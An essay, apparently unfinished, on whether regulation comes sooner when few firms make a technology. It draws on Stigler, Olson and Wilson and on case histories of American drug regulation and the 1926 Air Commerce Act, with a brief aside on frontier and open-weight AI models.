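# Does regulation arrive sooner when only a few firms make a technology?

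## What regulatory lag is and how the number of producers could affect it

Regulatory lag is the time between the arrival of a technology, or the first evidence that it does harm, and the first binding rule on it. (Economists who study electricity and gas companies also use the phrase for the delay before a regulator lets a utility change its prices.) Governments have mostly acted on new products after people had bought them, and often after the products had injured some of the buyers. The delay varies widely from one technology to another, and the number of producers is a plausible reason why. A few companies build most of the world's large airliners, while encryption software comes from programmers in many countries, some of whom governments cannot identify. A rule for the airliner companies looks easier to write and enforce, but those companies are also better placed to fight one, and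 it is not obvious which effect matters more.

The histories of medicines, aircraft, automobiles, chemicals, encryption, social media and AI are all relevant to the question. Comparing them requires measuring the lag the same way each time, which is harder than it seems from the definition.

### Which dates to count from, and to

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a company puts a machine on sale in 1900. In 1910 a doctor publishes the first account of the injuries it causes. A city makes operators carry a licence from 1912, the national legislature sets a design standard for manufacturers in 1940, and an inspector first fines a manufacturer under that standard in 1945. The lag, in years, is then any of these:

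| Counting from | To the first rule on users (1912) | To the first rule on producers (1940) | To the first enforcement against a producer (1945) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale (1900) | 12 | 40 | 45 |
| First documented harm (1910) | 2 | 30 | 35 |

Both two years and forty-five years are accurate descriptions of how long this government took to react. Real cases have gaps this large. Connecticut limited the speed of motorists in 1901, but Congress did not authorise binding safety standards for car manufacturers until 1966.

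The operator's licence is a user rule, which binds the people who operate a technology, while the design standard is a producer rule, which binds those who make or sell it. The number of makers should matter mainly for producer rules, since a police officer can stop an unlicensed driver whoever built the car. A small, well-organised industry might even welcome user rules, because they put the duty on someone else. An early user rule can therefore hide a long delay before a producer rule, so the two need separate dates. First enforcement also needs its own date, because a legislature can pass a rule without providing the money or power to enforce it.

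Choosing the starting date is harder. The date of first sale is usually easy to find, but counting from it includes all the years when nobody had reason to worry. The first documented harm is closer to what people have in mind when they complain that the law was slow, but its date depends on who was looking and who held the evidence. If three companies own the only test results and keep them private, the public record of harm starts late, and the measured lag shrinks by the years of concealment. Regulation of concentrated industries would then look faster than it was. A published warning can also come before the first sale, in which case counting from the warning gives the longer lag. No starting date is right for every purpose, so a comparison that relies on one should name it.

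The comparison requires five dates for each technology: first sale, first documented harm or published warning, first user rule, first producer rule and first enforcement. It also requires rough counts of the producers when the harm became known and when the rule came.

Producers need to be counted both before and after a rule, because rules change their number. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) reports that the number of American trucking firms federally licensed to carry freight between states fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, although the freight they hauled had grown greatly. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a similar point Sam Peltzman made about banks, that the Dodd-Frank financial rules of 2010 were expensive to comply with and many smaller banks left the business. Anyone who counted only after the rule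 would find a few large firms and might wrongly conclude that their small number had brought the rule about.

### Why few makers could bring rules sooner

Governments can only regulate people they can find. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) argues that the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is "relatively legible to the law" because a small number of firms build them. Ball concludes that the state can begin to oversee this development without a huge increase in its own capacity. Stigler gave examples of the opposite case, in which many people supply a service. He pointed out that no one could easily restrict the supply of domestic servants, and that bus companies had no efficient way to suppress private car-pooling.

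If five firms make a product and a yearly inspection costs the regulator $10,000 per site, inspecting all five costs $50,000 a year. If 50,000 workshops make it instead, inspecting them all costs $500 million. A regulator would inspect only a sample, but even inspecting one workshop in a hundred would cost $5 million a year, a hundred times the cost for the five firms, and each workshop would be inspected once a century on average. The cost of lawsuits and orders to stop selling rises with the number of producers in much the same way. Legislators have less reason to pass a law they expect to be unenforceable, so the cost of enforcement can lengthen the lag before a law is passed.

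Some firms also want rules. An official approval can reassure customers who would otherwise stay away. It can also keep rivals out. Peltzman observed that large established drug companies bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators do. Stigler proposed more broadly that every industry with enough political power will try to use the state to control entry. He argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, with exceptions such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. People now call the general idea that a regulator serves the firms it regulates more than the public "regulatory capture". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

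His most relevant example is trucking, then a new technology. Trucks rarely carried freight between American cities before 1925 because engines and roads were not good enough. By 1930 they carried about 4 per cent of intercity freight, and by the early 1930s every state regulated their size and weight, a lag of under ten years from the start of serious intercity use. Railways influenced these rules. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

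Stigler then tested the pattern across the states. He expected higher weight limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (trucks competed poorly over long distances) and where roads were good. The data showed all three relationships, which together accounted for about half the variation between states in the limit for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The link with good roads could also reflect concern for the road surface, since heavy trucks break up bad roads, but that concern is hard to square with the link to railway hauls. The organised industry in this case did not make trucks, so a handful of incumbents can apparently shorten the lag for a newcomer's technology, however many producers it has.

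Stigler also recorded the year in which each state first licensed entry to eleven occupations, from barbers to veterinarians. He tested whether licensing came earlier where an occupation was larger or more concentrated in big cities, where members could organise more easily. Taking the occupations together, licensing came earlier where they were more concentrated in cities, but size made no clear difference. Over half of the separate estimates were not statistically significant, and for embalmers the two factors explained almost none of the variation in timing. This modestly supports the idea that groups which organise easily get their rules sooner, though these were rules the groups wanted.

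### Why few makers could bring rules later

The same ease of organising helps small groups just as much when they oppose a rule. Peter Kahn (1990), in *The Politics of Unregulation*, criticised economists for overlooking this. He argued that their theory covers the relative strength of small groups but not what those groups want, so we should expect cases where the special favour is the absence of regulation. He cited the cotton and textile interests that had weakened standards for flammable fabrics.

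*The Logic of Collective Action* (Mancur Olson, 1965) argues, contrary to the usual assumption at the time, that rational members of a large group will not act on a common interest, because each gets the benefit whether or not he contributes and no single contribution makes a visible difference. Coercion or a private reward for joining can overcome this, but a small group often needs neither. Olson called a group "privileged" if some member gains enough from the common good to pay for all of it himself, and he thought most industries had few enough firms to be in that position or near it. As evidence, he noted that 825 of the 1,247 organisations in a congressional index of lobbies represented business, and that 153 of 421 trade associations in metal products had fewer than twenty members.

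In the example of the five firms, a safety rule would cost each firm $20 million, or $100 million in all. It would be worth $3 each to 100 million people, or $300 million in all, so the rule is worth having. If a campaign to stop it cost $5 million, any one of the firms would save $20 million by paying for the whole campaign itself, so at least one would pay. The public could match that campaign for five cents each, but each person knows that their own five cents would change nothing, and even finding out that the rule exists would take more than $3 worth of their time. As a result, only the firms lobby. Textbooks use similar examples. *Special Interest Politics* has ten companies facing $8 million in costs against a gain of $10 for every American.

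With 50,000 workshops, the same $100 million comes to $2,000 each. A contribution of $100 from every workshop would fund the campaign, but each owner has a reason to leave it to the others. The workshops are therefore weak opponents unless they already belong to an association for some other reason. Olson's examples of what keeps members include trade statistics, credit references and technical journals. The rule might well pass, but inspecting all the workshops would then cost $500 million, more than the $300 million the rule is worth. Many producers are harder to inspect than a few, but they are also worse at lobbying. Which effect is bigger depends on numbers that differ between industries, so answering the question requires looking at cases.

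The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave the standard account of how such fights go. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) sets out his four types, which depend on who bears the costs of a policy and who gets the benefits. In majoritarian politics, both are spread widely. In interest-group politics, both fall on narrow groups, and organised lobbies fight each other. In client politics, a narrow group gains and everyone else bears a small cost, as with a tax loophole. In entrepreneurial politics, a narrow group bears the costs and everyone else gains a little, as with the safety rule on five firms. Only the opponents of such a rule are organised, so the normal result is stalemate. The entrepreneur is the politician or campaigner who can break the stalemate by rousing the people who stand to gain.

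People who would benefit from safety rules are harder to rouse than the beneficiaries of most causes. Charles Cameron, a political scientist at Princeton, notes in The Political Analyst's Toolkit's *Assessing the Lay of the Land* that the future victims of gun violence cannot organise because they do not yet know who they are. A disaster changes this because its victims are known and have families. A trigger event is a disaster or scandal after which legislators quickly adopt a rule that had stalled. R. Shep Melnick's *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998) credits the political scientist Marver Bernstein with observing in 1955 that most regulatory laws come out of short periods of intense agitation. Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue in their book *Billionaire Backlash* that scandals turn latent opinion into outrage and, as a review in Prospect puts it, make it temporarily too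 embarrassing for legislators to stand in the way. The introduction to their interview in Niskanen Center's *Can Corporate Scandals Reinvigorate Democracy* describes scandals' record of producing policy change as mixed, especially in the United States.

If this is right, the lag for a concentrated industry is largely the wait for a trigger event, and it should depend on the kind of harm as much as on the number of firms. A crash that kills eighty people makes the news, while a chemical that raises the rate of some cancer over thirty years may never cause public outrage. Among industries with few makers, lags should then be short where accidents are sudden and visible, and very long where harm is slow. Having few makers might even shorten the lag once a crisis comes, since reporters and legislators can point to a particular company.

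Stalemate may be less reliable than this implies. Pamela Oliver, in *Paradox of Group Size*, objects to Olson that empirical studies often find more collective action in larger groups, which have more resources and more potential contributors. Melnick calls Olson's model "seriously incomplete". By its logic American environmental groups should hardly exist, yet several have survived for decades on small donations and helped to force companies to spend enormous sums on pollution control. Melnick also doubts that industry often gets such rules by itself. He borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's image of Baptists and bootleggers, who both want bars closed on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers for business reasons, and adds that the bootleggers are usually the junior partners.

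Olson limited the claim, writing that an industry is strong on matters that concern it alone but much weaker on questions that divide the whole country, where it has to face other large organisations. This fits the trigger-event explanation rather well, since a disaster can turn a technical matter into a national one.

Wilson rejected any single explanation of regulatory politics. Cameron objects to Wilson's own scheme because who bears a policy's costs is itself a result of politics, and so cannot simply explain the politics. Cameron instead sorts disputes by which side is organised. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* describes entrepreneurial politics as unexpectedly powerful in America between 1966 and 1994. A producer rule from 1966 and one from 1906 were therefore made under different political conditions, and a difference in their lags may have nothing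 to do with the number of makers. Comparing a part of one technology made by few firms with a part made by many, in the same period, gives better evidence than comparing technologies decades apart.

### Not knowing, and not keeping up

Some delay would occur even if nobody lobbied. David Collingridge described the reason in 1980, and Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* (2016) gives the usual summary of the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee what needs changing. By the time its effects are clear, it is in wide use, and changing it is slow and expensive. This second problem depends on how many people use the technology, not how many firms make it. If one company supplies a product to a billion people, a regulator who wants to alter it has only one firm to contact but still faces a very hard decision.

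The pacing problem is lawyers' term for technology changing faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can respond, which leaves some products under obsolete rules and others under none. It can cause a long lag, but people sometimes cite it where it does not apply. If a product has stayed the same for thirty years and the legislature has considered and dropped a rule on it in each decade, legislators have had time to respond, and the rule is missing because somebody stopped it.

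### Few makers, known makers and products that can be called back

The phrase "few producers" conflates three things: how many makers there are, whether the authorities can identify them, and whether others can copy the product or its maker can recall it. These often occur together, as when a drug company makes a pill in its own registered factory and can recall a bad batch, but not always. A large city has thousands of restaurants, but health inspectors can cope because every one has a street address. A single programmer can publish software under her own name and obey a court order the next morning, while strangers go on copying the program.

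The number of makers affects how well they lobby and how much it costs to inspect them. Officials can inspect or sue only the makers they can identify. If people can copy the product freely, an order to its maker may not affect the copies already in use.

AI has examples of nearly every combination. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls, so the developer can withdraw it. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Ball notes that developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor how people use them, and that anyone with the parameters can remove the safeguards, often cheaply. This can be true even when the developer is a large, famous company. Ball also expects the ability to build such systems to spread quickly to smaller actors whom the state will find hard to see. A count of makers taken at the first warning could therefore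 be badly out of date by the time a rule arrives.

Delay also does more harm when people can copy the product. A regulator that issues an aircraft rule two years late can still ground every airliner in service until its owner has fixed it, but an equally late software rule doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

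## Medicines: from patent remedies to drug approval

At the start of the twentieth century Congress passed two laws that treated makers of medicines differently. The Biologics Control Act of 1902 required firms that sold vaccines and antitoxins across state lines to hold a licence and submit to inspection. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 mostly required the makers of ordinary medicines to label them honestly. Few establishments made vaccines, while a great many made pills and tonics, so the two laws allow a first comparison within one sector and one decade.

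### Antitoxins and tonics

Diphtheria antitoxin came from the blood of horses injected with diphtheria toxin. *Biologics Centennial* (Junod, 2002) recounts that the German company Hoechst began selling it soon after a successful trial in Berlin at the end of 1891, and that American laboratories quickly followed. City and state health departments made the first standardised serum in the United States. Commercial firms then learned to maintain the temperatures and sterile conditions it required. H. K. Mulford Company and, some years later, Lederle Laboratories became large producers, according to Emrich (2015) in *Diphtheria Antitoxin, Biologicals, and the Growth of Mulford and Lederle Laboratories*.

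In late 1901 a five-year-old girl in St. Louis died of tetanus after a dose of antitoxin. Health officials traced the serum to a horse named Jim, which had given more than 30 quarts before catching tetanus. Staff had put the horse down, but two officials had let some of the contaminated serum go out, and twelve more children died. Soon afterward nine children in New Jersey died from contaminated smallpox vaccine. Frightened parents refused antitoxin, and Chicago's death rate from diphtheria rose by a third, according to Wellcome Collection.

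President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Biologics Control Act on 1 July 1902, and the first regulations took effect on 21 August 1903, according to FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002). Makers had to renew their licences every year, put a qualified scientist in charge of production and print an expiry date on the label, and the government could suspend or revoke a licence. The law came less than a year after the St. Louis deaths, and the binding rules came less than two years after them. Regulation arrived about a decade after antitoxin first went on sale and several decades after smallpox vaccine did.

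The number of makers was only one reason for this speed. The medical society of the District of Columbia proposed the bill, the District's commissioners steered it through committee, and hardly anyone noticed. The serum that killed the St. Louis children came from a city laboratory, so commercial firms had no product to defend in that case, and they stood to gain from a licence that reassured parents. Many makers went out of business once licensing began, so the industry was less concentrated in 1901 than it soon became.

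Patent remedies were a much larger trade. Most had no patent, but their makers kept the formula secret and protected the brand name. By 1906 Americans could buy tens of thousands of brands. Some contained large amounts of alcohol, opium or cocaine, and doctors had complained about them for decades. The first general food and drug bill reached Congress in 1879, and members introduced more than a hundred before one passed.

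Patent medicine makers had a trade body, the Proprietary Association, founded in 1881, which may have helped them lobby despite their large number. They also bought a great deal of newspaper advertising. In 1905 *Collier's* revealed that their standard contracts let them cancel the advertising if the state passed a law hostile to their business, which gave newspaper owners a reason to oppose such laws.

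The 1906 Act passed within months of those articles and of Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about the meatpacking industry. Law and Libecap, in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, credit several groups with its passage. Some producers wanted an advantage over rivals, and reformers wanted reliable information about quality. Journalists and their allies in the civil service largely determined when the Act passed.

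Under the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, makers had to name certain dangerous ingredients on the label and could not lie about what a bottle contained. They did not need a licence or anyone's permission to sell. The Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the Act did not cover false promises of a cure. Congress banned those in 1912, but only where prosecutors could prove intent to defraud.

Enforcing even these modest rules against so many firms was hard. According to the FDA, the government's Drug Laboratory began as a one-man operation. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, reports that Harvey Wiley, the chemist who had campaigned for the law, expected offenders to reform once his staff had found their violations and explained them. In 1908, in the first drug case to reach trial, a court fined the maker of a headache mixture called Cuforhedake Brane-Fude $700.

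Regulation therefore came later for the larger group of makers, and it was weaker. But the licensing system also had a gap, because officials could not refuse a licence for an ineffective vaccine or serum. Coleman (2017), in *Early Developments in the Regulation of Biologics*, finds that they read the 1902 Act narrowly because they did not want worthless products to carry a government licence.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937

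By the 1930s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), successor to Wiley's bureau, wanted a new law. FDA's *Part II* lists the agency's aims, including standards for foods, a ban on false medical claims, the right to inspect factories and control over advertising. Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill in June 1933. Remedy makers, advertisers and newspapers fought it, and it stalled for more than four years.

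Sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, was selling well as tablets and powder in 1937 when salesmen for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported demand for a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting industrial solvent. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous, which no law required it to do. The company made 240 gallons and sent out 633 shipments in September.

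On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the solvent as the poison. The FDA heard of the deaths three days later from a doctor in New York and sent inspectors to Bristol. The company had already sent more than a thousand telegrams asking for the product back, without mentioning any danger. It sent a second round at the FDA's insistence, warning that the product might be fatal.

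Nearly the whole FDA field force of 239 inspectors and chemists then went looking for the bottles. They used the company's shipping lists to find the wholesalers, then the druggists and doctors, and finally the patients. Finding the patients was slowest, because some druggists had sold the elixir without recording a name and some prescriptions gave no address. One salesman refused to say where he had left his samples until officials in Texas put him in jail.

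The inspectors accounted for about 234 gallons, and the deaths came from the remaining six or so. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* counts 71 adults and 34 children among the dead, who had taken the drug for complaints ranging from gonorrhoea to sore throats. Watkins later killed himself.

The agency had no power to act against a medicine for being poisonous. It could seize the stock only because the word "elixir" implied that the mixture contained alcohol, which it did not. Massengill pleaded guilty to misbranding and paid $26,100, a record fine under the 1906 Act.

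President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of the disaster and five years after Copeland's first bill. The disaster led to the bill's passage and added a requirement that makers show a new drug was safe before selling it. This was still a mild form of premarket approval. Henninger explains in *Drug Lag* that the FDA had sixty days to object, and if it did nothing the drug could go on sale.

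### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Twenty years later the prescription drug business was far more concentrated, with a few dozen large companies making most of the output. In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired a subcommittee on monopoly, opened hearings on drug prices, which produced evidence of high mark-ups and of drugs with little proof that they worked. His bill of April 1961 would have required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to license patented drugs to competitors after three years. Drug companies and their allies in the Senate opposed it. In June 1962 senators and administration officials met without Kefauver and cut the bill down, and he denounced the result on the Senate floor.

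Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960 an American company, Wm. S. Merrell, applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was weak, and each time she asked for more data, the sixty-day review period restarted. The German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961, after doctors had linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Thousands of these babies were born in Europe. Far fewer were born in the United States, although Merrell had given the drug to more than a thousand doctors for trials, and at least seventeen babies there were affected.

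*The Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on 15 July 1962. Congress passed a strengthened bill without a dissenting vote, and President John F. Kennedy signed it on 10 October. Previously, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected in time. Now the FDA had to approve the drug first, and the company had to prove that it worked. The final law left out Kefauver's patent clause. Concentrated producers thus lost on drug approval, which the scandal had made a public issue, but won on prices, which mattered a good deal to their profits.

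Henninger, who wrote *The Wall Street Journal*'s editorials on drug regulation in the 1980s, objects that the reform did not match the disaster, because thalidomide was unsafe and the existing safety law had caught it, yet Congress added a test of efficacy. He cites Peltzman's 1974 finding that the number of effective new drugs fell from an average of 43 a year in the decade before the amendments to 16 a year in the decade after. Peltzman also found that the rules made it harder to introduce rivals to existing drugs. Other economists replied that the decline had started before 1962 and also occurred in other countries, so the law probably caused only part of it. If Peltzman was even partly right, the rule made an already concentrated industry more concentrated.

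### What the disasters explain and what the number of makers explains

The table compares the four laws. Its third column gives the year a general bill first reached Congress or, for the 1962 law, the year that particular bill did.

| Law | Makers at the time | First bill | Trigger event | Trigger to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologics Control Act, 1902 | Few firms, plus public laboratories | None before the deaths | Antitoxin deaths, late 1901 | Under a year |
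| Pure Food and Drugs Act, 1906 | Very many | 1879 | Magazine exposés and *The Jungle*, 1905–06 | Under a year |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Many | 1933 | Elixir deaths, October 1937 | 8 months |
| Drug Amendments, 1962 | A few dozen large firms | 1961 | Thalidomide reports, July 1962 | 3 months |

Congress acted within a year of each trigger event, whether the makers were few or many. The wait before the trigger varied much more. It lasted 27 years and four years for the two industries with many makers, and zero and about one year for the two with few. This modestly supports the idea that few makers bring earlier rules, but four laws are a small sample, and Congress and the FDA were both far more active in 1962 than in 1879. The wait also depended on luck. If Massengill had used a harmless solvent, Copeland's bill might have stayed stuck for years, even though the number of drug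 companies would have been the same.

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, a study of the 1938 Act, note that scholars now routinely say that regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. They point out that these events differ greatly and include pieces of journalism, sudden disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak, and epidemics that emerge slowly. The table has a further weakness as evidence for the pattern. It lists only disasters that led to a law, since the others left no statute to look up.

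Someone also has to be ready to use the disaster to push for regulation. According to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Carpenter's book *Reputation and Power* documents how FDA officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence. In 1937 the agency already had a bill before Congress, a travelling exhibition of dangerous products and allies in the national women's organisations. In 1962 Kefauver had two and a half years of testimony to draw on. The 1902 bill had no such campaign behind it, but it also faced no organised opposition.

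The number of makers seems to matter more once a rule exists. In 1955 two batches of polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus, and more than 260 people contracted polio. On 7 May the Surgeon General recommended stopping all polio vaccination until officials had inspected every factory. Inspecting them all was practical because only a handful of licensed companies made the vaccine.

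Premarket approval extends some of this advantage to industries with many makers. Under the 1906 Act, the government had to find each bad product in the shops, test it and go to court. Under the 1938 and 1962 laws, a company that wants to sell a new drug must go to the regulator first, at its own expense. The method fails if sellers can legally go around it, or if they ignore it and there are too many to pursue, and both have happened at the FDA.

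### Dietary supplements

In 1989 an epidemic of a painful and sometimes fatal muscle disease broke out among Americans who took L-tryptophan, an amino acid sold as a sleep aid. About 1,500 people fell ill and more than thirty died. Investigators traced most cases to a single Japanese manufacturer, Showa Denko. The epidemic closely resembled the elixir disaster in that it involved one identifiable firm, a sudden illness and dozens of deaths.

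The next law, the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, loosened control instead. It is one of the few to do so among the major laws since 1902 listed in *History of Federal Regulation*, an overview by critics of the FDA. Makers of vitamins, herbs and similar products do not need approval before sale, though they must notify the FDA before using a new ingredient. Otherwise, once a product is on sale, the FDA has to show that it is unsafe.

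Supplement makers were numerous and mostly small, but they had millions of loyal customers. When the FDA proposed stricter rules in the early 1990s, health-food shops urged shoppers to write to Congress, which received an enormous number of letters. Olson's logic predicts that consumers will not organise, but the shops organised these consumers, who wanted to protect their access to supplements. People who took the elixir had no comparable attachment to it. A trigger event may lead to regulation only if users feel betrayed by the product, and most supplement users felt threatened by the regulator instead.

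The 1994 Act also slowed later action. Users of ephedra, a herbal stimulant in many weight-loss products, reported strokes and heart attacks in the 1990s, and the FDA proposed limits in 1997. One large seller, Metabolife, did not hand over more than 13,000 customer complaints until 2002. Steve Bechler, a young baseball pitcher, died in February 2003 after taking an ephedra product. The FDA's ban took effect in April 2004, seven years after the proposed limits. About 4,000 supplements were on the market in 1994, and by 2019 the FDA commissioner put the number at 50,000 or more.

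### Compounded weight-loss drugs

In compounding, a pharmacist makes a medicine to suit a particular patient, such as a liquid for someone who cannot swallow tablets. State boards have traditionally supervised compounding, and compounded drugs do not go through FDA approval. In 2012 contaminated steroid injections from one Massachusetts firm, the New England Compounding Center, caused a fungal meningitis outbreak that killed more than sixty people. Congress responded in November 2013, fourteen months after the outbreak began, with a law that created a category of larger compounders called outsourcing facilities. These facilities register voluntarily with the FDA and accept its inspections.

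Novo Nordisk makes the approved versions of semaglutide (Ozempic and Wegovy), and Eli Lilly makes those of tirzepatide (Mounjaro and Zepbound). Both are GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite. When demand exceeded supply, the FDA put the drugs on its shortage list, which legally allowed compounders to copy them. Fierce Healthcare's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding* reports that once supplies recovered, companies could no longer legally sell mass-marketed copies, but many argued that slightly adjusted doses made their versions personal prescriptions.

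The same active ingredient is therefore sold by two companies that the FDA reviewed in advance and by many pharmacies and telehealth firms that it did not. *Compounding Pharmacies for Weight-Loss Drugs Are Booming. Should You Trust Them?* (Semuels, 2026) describes a 72-year-old woman whose own doctor had declined to prescribe a GLP-1 drug. A telehealth site arranged a prescription after a short questionnaire, and a compounding pharmacy supplied tirzepatide for $250 a month, compared with $399 from Lilly. Novo estimated that a million people were taking compounded versions, according to BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s*.

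The FDA declared the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. Novo and Lilly sued compounders, with mixed results, while the agency stayed largely quiet. Then, on 9 September 2025, the FDA sent more than 40 warning letters, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA puts compounded weight loss drug advertising in its crosshairs*. Those letters were mainly about advertising. The agency later sent 30 more, and then another 25 in June 2026 to telehealth companies, some of which had claimed that their products came from an "FDA-approved pharmacy", according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026).

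In spring 2026 the agency also proposed restricting the outsourcing facilities. They may use a bulk ingredient only if the finished drug is in shortage or the ingredient is on a list of substances for which there is a clinical need. FDA's *List of Bulk Drug Substances for Which There Is a Clinical Need* (2026) proposes to leave semaglutide, tirzepatide and liraglutide, an older GLP-1 drug, off that list. The test is whether something about the approved drug makes it medically unsuitable for some patients, and a lower price does not count as a clinical need. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said in the agency's announcement (2026) that the step would "preserve the integrity of the drug approval process".

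The proposal covers registered firms, which are the easiest to find. It does not cover ordinary compounding pharmacies, as the Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding told its members in *FDA moves to exclude three GLP-1s from 503B compounding*. There are thousands of these pharmacies. In July 2026 nearly one patient in five was still taking a cheaper alternative, according to Bilodeau (2026), *Compounders maintain a firm grip on the GLP-1 market*. In September the FDA warned a major compounding pharmacy that it had broken the law by making copies in "inordinate amounts", according to CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?*. In October a compounder recalled its version of tirzepatide, according to Gardner (2026), *GLP-1 compounder issues recall for copycat Zepbound*.

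The producer rule for these drugs has existed since 1938, and the delay is in enforcing it. Part of the delay comes from the number of firms, since a warning letter to one telehealth firm doesn't stop the next one. Part comes from price, because patients who save $149 a month are unlikely to complain to the regulator. Government policy has also been inconsistent. In October 2026 the health department decided to let small compounding pharmacies make six peptides (short chains of amino acids) that the FDA has never approved (Lupkin, 2026, *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides*).

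Lawyers writing in JD Supra's *A "New Era" of Consumer Medicine?* doubt that the current compounding statutes are enough to achieve the FDA's aims. They expect Congress to leave the statutes unchanged unless a health emergency forces it to act.

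## Aircraft: an industry that asked for federal rules

Most drug makers resisted federal law until a disaster overwhelmed their opposition, but American aircraft makers asked for a federal law in 1921. They got it five years later, more than 22 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight in December 1903. An Army lieutenant, Thomas Selfridge, had died in a 1908 crash with Orville Wright at the controls, and Connecticut had begun licensing pilots in 1911. But until the law passed, no federal official had any peacetime power to test civilian pilots or inspect civilian aircraft.

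### Barnstormers and manufacturers

After the First World War the government sold its Curtiss JN-4 "Jenny" training planes, which had cost about $5,000 new, for as little as $200, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Barnstormers*. Former military pilots bought them and flew from town to town, landing in farmers' fields, performing stunts and selling rides for one to five dollars. These barnstormers needed no licence, and nobody inspected their planes.

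TIME reported at the time that the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, the industry's trade body, had counted about 1,200 civilian aircraft in 1922, half flown by established companies and half by "gypsy" pilots. The companies had 12 accidents that injured seven people, and the gypsy pilots had 122 that injured 100. In 1923 barnstorming accidents killed 85 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

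The Chamber wanted Congress to act, and its comparison favoured its members. It counted accidents per aircraft, but a barnstormer selling short rides took off and landed far more often than most company pilots. One large troupe, the Gates Flying Circus, reportedly carried about a million passengers between 1922 and 1928 without seriously injuring any of them. Good organisation did not guarantee safety either. The Post Office flew its own airmail with trained pilots, and only eight of the first forty were alive eight years later, according to *Taking Off* (Johnson, 2011). Still, a tenfold gap in accidents is probably too large to come entirely from the Chamber's counting method.

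Barnstormers hurt manufacturers by flying cheap surplus planes that competed with new ones and by crashing in front of potential customers. Johnson explains that manufacturers hoped airworthiness certificates would weed out unsafe designs and make the public trust the rest. Would-be airlines feared a patchwork of state and local rules, and both groups wanted the government to mark and light air routes. Even if an airline inspected its planes thoroughly, passengers could not tell it from a careless one. A government certificate would solve that problem, and it would cost the barnstormers much more than it would cost the companies.

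In 1921 more than fifty executives petitioned the President for federal leadership. That December, Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover called aviation "the only industry that favors having itself regulated" by Washington, in a letter that Johnson quotes. He was exaggerating, since many of the occupations Stigler studied had also sought licensing.

Aircraft manufacturing was not concentrated. Boeing built aircraft in a barn with fewer than a dozen staff, and most makers considered an order large even when it was for fewer than ten planes. But the manufacturers were few enough to meet in Hoover's office, and they had trade associations, which the barnstormers mostly lacked.

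### Why a willing industry waited five years

Several bills failed between 1921 and 1925. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, blames a divided lobby, public suspicion of an "aviation trust" that had profited from wartime contracts, and congressmen who thought regulation belonged to the states. Hoover also alienated some allies by mishandling the drafting of a bill. Johnson, drawing on the historian Nick Komons, adds that the public was not demanding a law, so Congress felt pressure only from the industry. A small organised group may find it much easier to stop a law than to pass one, because a bill needs a majority at every stage.

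Two things changed the situation in 1925. In February the Kelly Act allowed the Post Office to hire private companies to carry airmail, and by the end of the year it had awarded nine contracts, according to *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*. Private pilots would soon be carrying the mail without having passed any examination. Then in September the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm, killing 14 of its crew, and a Navy seaplane went missing on its way to Hawaii. General Billy Mitchell, the Army's most outspoken advocate of air power, accused the government of criminal neglect.

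President Calvin Coolidge had Mitchell court-martialled and asked an old friend, the banker Dwight Morrow, to chair an inquiry. Morrow's board heard 99 witnesses and recommended a bureau of air navigation in the Commerce Department. The Senate passed a bill in December, and the House passed its own in April by 229 votes to 80 (Voteview, *69th Congress > House > Vote 39*). Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926.

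The law came eight months after the *Shenandoah* crash, the same interval as between the elixir deaths and the 1938 drug law. The crash had even less to do with the law's provisions than thalidomide had with proof of efficacy, since nobody on board was a civilian passenger and the Act did not regulate military aircraft.

### What the Act required

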